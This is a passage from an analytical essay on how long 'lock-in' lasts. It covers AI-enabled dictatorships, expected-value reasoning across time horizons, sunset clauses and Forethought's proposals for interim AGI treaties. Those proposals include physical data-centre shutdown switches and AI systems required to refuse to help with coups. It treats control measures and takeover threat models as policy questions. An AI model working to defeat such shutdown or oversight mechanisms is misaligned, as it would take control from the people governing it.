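One can resist this conclusion by treating freedom as a right that no total amount of welfare can outweigh, or by arguing that a free society could reduce its own risk. If life under the dictatorship were worse than not existing, its long duration would make it worse, and the conclusion would reverse. A regime matters more the longer it would last, but whether that is a reason to prevent it depends on what life under it would be like and what would happen otherwise.

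### What is at stake without a long lock-in?

Karnofsky says that lock-in raises the stakes of this century but that most of his argument holds without it, because the handover from humans to digital people or AI systems would still matter. He thinks discussions of AI's consequences neglect this handover, whether or not anything stays fixed afterwards. He is more troubled by doubts about whether AI will change the world quickly, or very much at all, because those doubts would undermine the rest of his argument too.

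He also argues that this century could be the most important even if lock-in never happens. In the long run, governments might make whatever they choose permanent, competition might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, or the world might stay open and unpredictable. If all three futures are possible now and this century determines which one occurs, he would call it the most important century even if the world stayed open.

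This reason still depends on something lasting. Karnofsky suggests that an open world might need specific measures to prevent lock-in and unrestrained competition. If those measures failed after a few centuries, the choice would arise again, and a later century could be just as decisive. His point about the handover to digital people or AI systems doesn't have this problem, because a handover could happen only once, even if its effects on later events soon became unpredictable. But that point shows that the century matters to humanity without showing that our choices predictably improve the next billion years.

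A lock-in lasting only a century would also justify a large effort to prevent it. The regime that makes life a tenth worse for 8 billion people would cause a loss of 80 billion QALYs in that time. At the price Tarsney uses for public health, 10,000 QALYs per million dollars, producing the same benefit would cost $8 trillion, even if the price never rose as the cheapest opportunities ran out. A billion-dollar programme to prevent the regime would therefore do as much good per dollar as the health spending if it reduced the chance of such a century by 1 in 8,000.

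If the regime would last a trillion years, reducing its probability by 1 in 80 trillion would be enough. But a programme with so small an effect would be impossible to distinguish from one that made the regime slightly more likely, and over a trillion years that mistake would do as much expected harm as the intended reduction would do good.

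## Which horizon suits which purpose?

Someone who wants to protect people now alive needs a horizon of only a few decades. If a regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year took power today, an adult with 40 years left to live would on average spend 33 of them under it. The regime has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years, yet it would do this person more than four-fifths of the harm that a permanent one could. Even a few years can be long enough. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* opens with the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. The horizon would lengthen if medicine stopped ageing, because people now alive could then spend centuries under the same rulers.

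The useful horizon for a law or treaty is the next date when people could realistically change it. Legislators considering an AI-run police force, for example, can ask whether the parliament of 2046 will still be able to shut it down, even though they cannot judge whether it will be tolerable in 3026. Calendar years may be the wrong unit if AI speeds up events. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a law set to expire after 20 years' worth of computation at the starting rate would last just under four years.

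A forecast that anyone can score has to succeed or fail while people still remember who made it, which in practice means within a decade or two. The survival of a single regime is a poor subject for such a forecast. Over ten years, a regime with a yearly hazard of 1 in 1,000 has a 99% chance of surviving and one with a hazard of 1 in a million has a 99.999% chance, so survival hardly favours either estimate. It is more informative to forecast events on which a long lock-in would depend. Caplan's estimate offers an example. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he lowers his 5% for a thousand-year world totalitarian government to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. Anyone can count countries, and a forecaster could be right or wrong about the count in 2040. (To be consistent, Caplan can give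 a single world state at most a 20% chance, because 25% of anything higher would exceed his overall 5%.)

People who rank priorities for the far future should consider every duration that has a real probability, weighted by that probability and with no cutoff, because a small chance of an extremely long duration can make up most of the total. Their rankings depend on how long one project's effects last compared with another's.

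### Too short and too long

If the horizon is too short, ordinary durable institutions count as locked in. Under the exponential distribution of hazard rates used earlier, anything that has lasted nine times as long as the horizon has a 90% chance of lasting through it. For a horizon that ends in 2100, an institution needs to have lasted 666 years to reach that 90% chance, so the papacy and the Japanese monarchy both qualify. Neither fixes humanity's future in the way that writers on AI worry about. A campaign against lock-in that used this test would waste effort on institutions that people can reform or ignore. It might also weaken old courts and parliaments whose durability helps keep dictators out.

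For a thousand-year horizon, the same rule requires a 9,000-year record, and nobody can wait that long before acting. Even a generation may be too long to wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advanced AI will force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will be too slow.

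People therefore have to act on early signs or not at all. A few decades of survival is weak evidence of lock-in, because many fragile regimes last that long. A better sign is that a regime is removing the usual causes of collapse. For example, a government might replace its soldiers with machines loyal to one person and build an AI system to pursue that person's aims after death. That would deal with both mutiny and succession, and outsiders might notice within a few years.

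Suppose that 1 in 100 new dictatorships would last for millennia, and that 80% of those show this sign early on, as do 10% of the rest. A dictatorship that shows the sign then has about a 7.5% chance of lasting for millennia. That is far above the original 1%, but there would still be about twelve false alarms for every real case.

Whether 7.5% is enough depends on how drastic the response would be. A war would be a terrible response to a sign that is usually wrong. Forethought suggests milder measures, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and having more than one branch of government oversee those systems. These would be worth having even if the resulting regime would last only ten years, so nobody has to settle claims about the long horizon before adopting them. The long horizon matters for drastic measures that only a very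 long lock-in could justify. Some of those, such as the protective world government that Caplan worries about, could themselves end in dictatorship.

### When the horizon shifts within an argument

An argument can take its evidence from one horizon and its stakes from another. For example, someone might argue that AI could keep a dictator's regime in power for 50 years, that a dictatorship lasting a million years would be one of the worst things that could happen, and that preventing AI-enabled dictatorship is therefore one of the most important things anyone can do. Both premises may well be true, but the evidence covers 50 years, while the stakes depend on the dictatorship lasting a million.

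Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that such a regime will arise, and a 90% chance that it will then last for 50 years. Multiplying 10% by a million years gives 100,000 expected years of dictatorship. But if the regime's annual risk of ending stayed constant, it would last about 475 years on average, for an expected total of under 50 years. Reaching the conclusion requires the extra premise that a regime able to last for decades has a substantial probability, q, of lasting for millions of years. If q were 1%, the million-year case would contribute 1,000 expected years. The evidence about the first 50 years does not determine q. Either MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" or proof that AI could make the annual risk extremely low from the start would supply the missing premise.

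The way to test an argument is to write the horizon next to each step and look for a jump. 80,000 Hours starts from history: "So far, most totalitarian regimes have only survived for a few decades." The danger it describes is a regime that lasts "many millennia, or even in perpetuity". Between the two stands a rough estimate for the next century, which multiplies three probabilities:

- 25% that technology makes entrenchment possible
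- 25% that a leader or group tries it
- 5% that they gain a decisive advantage and "successfully entrench their rule".

The product is about 0.3%. None of the three probabilities has a duration. If "entrench" means for a few decades, the estimate needs to be multiplied by the chance that an entrenched regime lasts for millennia. If that chance is 10%, the estimate would fall to 0.03%.

On a more charitable reading, the 5% that 80,000 Hours gives for the last probability already covers the long horizon, and the argument holds. 80,000 Hours expects that AI could solve the problem of succession, which might let a dictatorship last for millennia instead of decades. It also says that stable totalitarianism would be hard to achieve "especially in a truly long-term sense", and gives this difficulty as a reason for setting the probability as low as 5%. But if the 5% covers the long horizon, the chance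 of a dictatorship that lasts only a few decades must be higher than 0.3%, so that figure would be too low for anyone concerned with people now alive.

MacAskill openly argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, that "short-term power entrenchment can be 'bootstrapped' into long-term lock-in". He concludes from the history of purges and persecutions only that rulers would probably try to entrench themselves "for at least a short time period". He then asks why rulers who had done this would not go on for a little longer. This is a good reason to expect repeated attempts, since almost any aim is easier to pursue from a position of power. He relies on the new technology to explain why the attempts would succeed. His argument therefore includes the extra premise, but he does not put a number on it, and a reader who thinks q is tiny can still accept all of his historical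 evidence.

One of his historical cases did have a very long effect. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. It has not recovered in the nearly 700 years since. It may be easier to destroy a belief permanently than to enforce one permanently, because once the believers are gone nobody has to keep up the effort.

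### Agreements with an end date

Lawmakers can also choose the horizon. Under a sunset clause, a law lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review date is weaker, because it obliges people to reconsider the law but leaves it in force if they cannot agree. Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to lapse, and told James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", which is also the typical life of a national constitution since 1789. Forethought quotes the letter and proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorise them. It finds this most compelling where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, as with rights for AI systems or the use of resources in space.

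If a government's powers come up for renewal every 20 years and each renewal has a 99.9% chance of passing, the powers have a 95% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Their chance of lasting a million years is practically zero, because that would take 50,000 renewals. Even a very small chance of refusal therefore rules out the longest lock-ins, as long as that chance never disappears. A ruler who controlled the vote could keep the same schedule with no risk of refusal.

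*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes a case in which a time limit worked against the strongest party. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but in 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. These gave it about 60% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. It promised to renegotiate later in exchange for quick and favourable terms. Talks opened in February 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American share at 40% and transferred management from Comsat, an American company, to Intelsat.

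The case is encouraging, but the circumstances were favourable. The United States wanted allies in the network because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, and other countries had to build or permit the ground stations. A country that controlled the first AGI might not need anyone's cooperation by the deadline. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the stakes are higher for AGI but still think the model is useful, and they point out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites.

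Other time limits have had mixed results. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A few well-known cases cannot show how often time limits hold, but they show that a temporary measure can become permanent by legal means.

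Proposals for AI now include such limits. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might effectively become a world government. It recommends an "explicitly interim" arrangement, because designing a good world government is very hard and people would do it better later, with more thought and help from AI. A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), drafts the treaty in plain English. Members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. Forethought presents both notes as work in progress.

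Five years could be a long time in the circumstances the treaty is meant for. If AI made change ten times faster, the interim terms would cover as much change as would otherwise take fifty years. The United States would hold 52% of the votes during that period and might be strong enough by the end to ignore the deadline. To prevent this, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could physically shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If technically feasible, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and unlocking it would require the consent of two-thirds of them. These measures would protect the deadline better than a promise, as long as they still worked against AI systems far more capable than today's.

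Space is a harder case. Forethought suggests temporary norms against claiming resources there, or rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that countries and companies are unlikely to agree to a serious delay, and that deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes is especially promising. By contrast, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* warns that treaties passed now could be worse than those that superintelligent AI might later help people write.

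An expiry date would address that worry but create a new danger. MacAskill thinks star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever claimed them in a gap between two treaties could keep them indefinitely. So when a deadline passes without agreement, powers should lapse, but a ban on an irreversible act should stay in force until people agree on its replacement.

### What should last?

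Some rules should arguably last as long as civilisation does. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought) suggests that we might want to enshrine some basic human rights. It adds that many groups would agree that certain catastrophes must never happen, such as the use of a weapon that could cause civilisation to collapse. A ban on such a weapon needs a long horizon because the knowledge of how to build it will not go away. If the ban came up for renewal every 20 years and passed 95% of the time, it would lapse after 400 years on average.

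Whoever enforced a permanent ban could also use the surveillance needed for enforcement to stay in power. People with any values could also use the same reasoning to justify lock-in. MacAskill remarks that it might seem "morally reckless" not to lock in one's values, given that fascists could take over later, but a fascist could say the same about liberals. And people can be badly wrong about what deserves to last. The American Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and protected that clause from amendment until the same year. Congress banned the trade as soon as the limit expired. If the founders had made the protection permanent, it would have been much harder to remove.

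Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compromise in which an institution is stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This works better for protecting rights than for banning weapons. Voters could add a right they had come to recognise, but if a majority could repeal the ban on a civilisation-ending weapon, a single mistaken repeal might be disastrous. The case for a very long horizon is strongest for a ban of that kind, as long as it covers a narrow list of weapons and places few limits on how people otherwise live. Even then, somebody has to be able to replace the enforcers if they abuse their power.

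### A vague claim, rewritten

80,000 Hours warns that dictators could use AI systems to "lock-in an unchanging, oppressive political regime for millennia to come". This specifies what would be locked in and roughly for how long, but not how much the regime could change, when it would begin, how likely it is or how much weight its later years should get.

A version for ranking long-term priorities could start from the 0.3% estimate for the next century. Suppose that this covers entrenchment for at least a few decades, and that one in three regimes entrenched in this way would last 1,000 years. The one in three is an invented figure, but it puts the extra premise where readers can dispute it. The claim then becomes:

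- **Feature:** a government rules at least one great power, imprisons its peaceful opponents, and cannot be removed by the people it governs. Its leaders and lesser laws may change.
- **Onset:** it takes power between 2026 and 2126.
- **Horizon:** it keeps all these characteristics for at least 1,000 years without a break.
- **Probability:** 0.1% for the onset and the duration together.
- **Discount rate:** zero, so a year of oppression counts equally whenever it occurs. At 0.5% a year, measured from the onset, the first 1,000 years would count as about 199.
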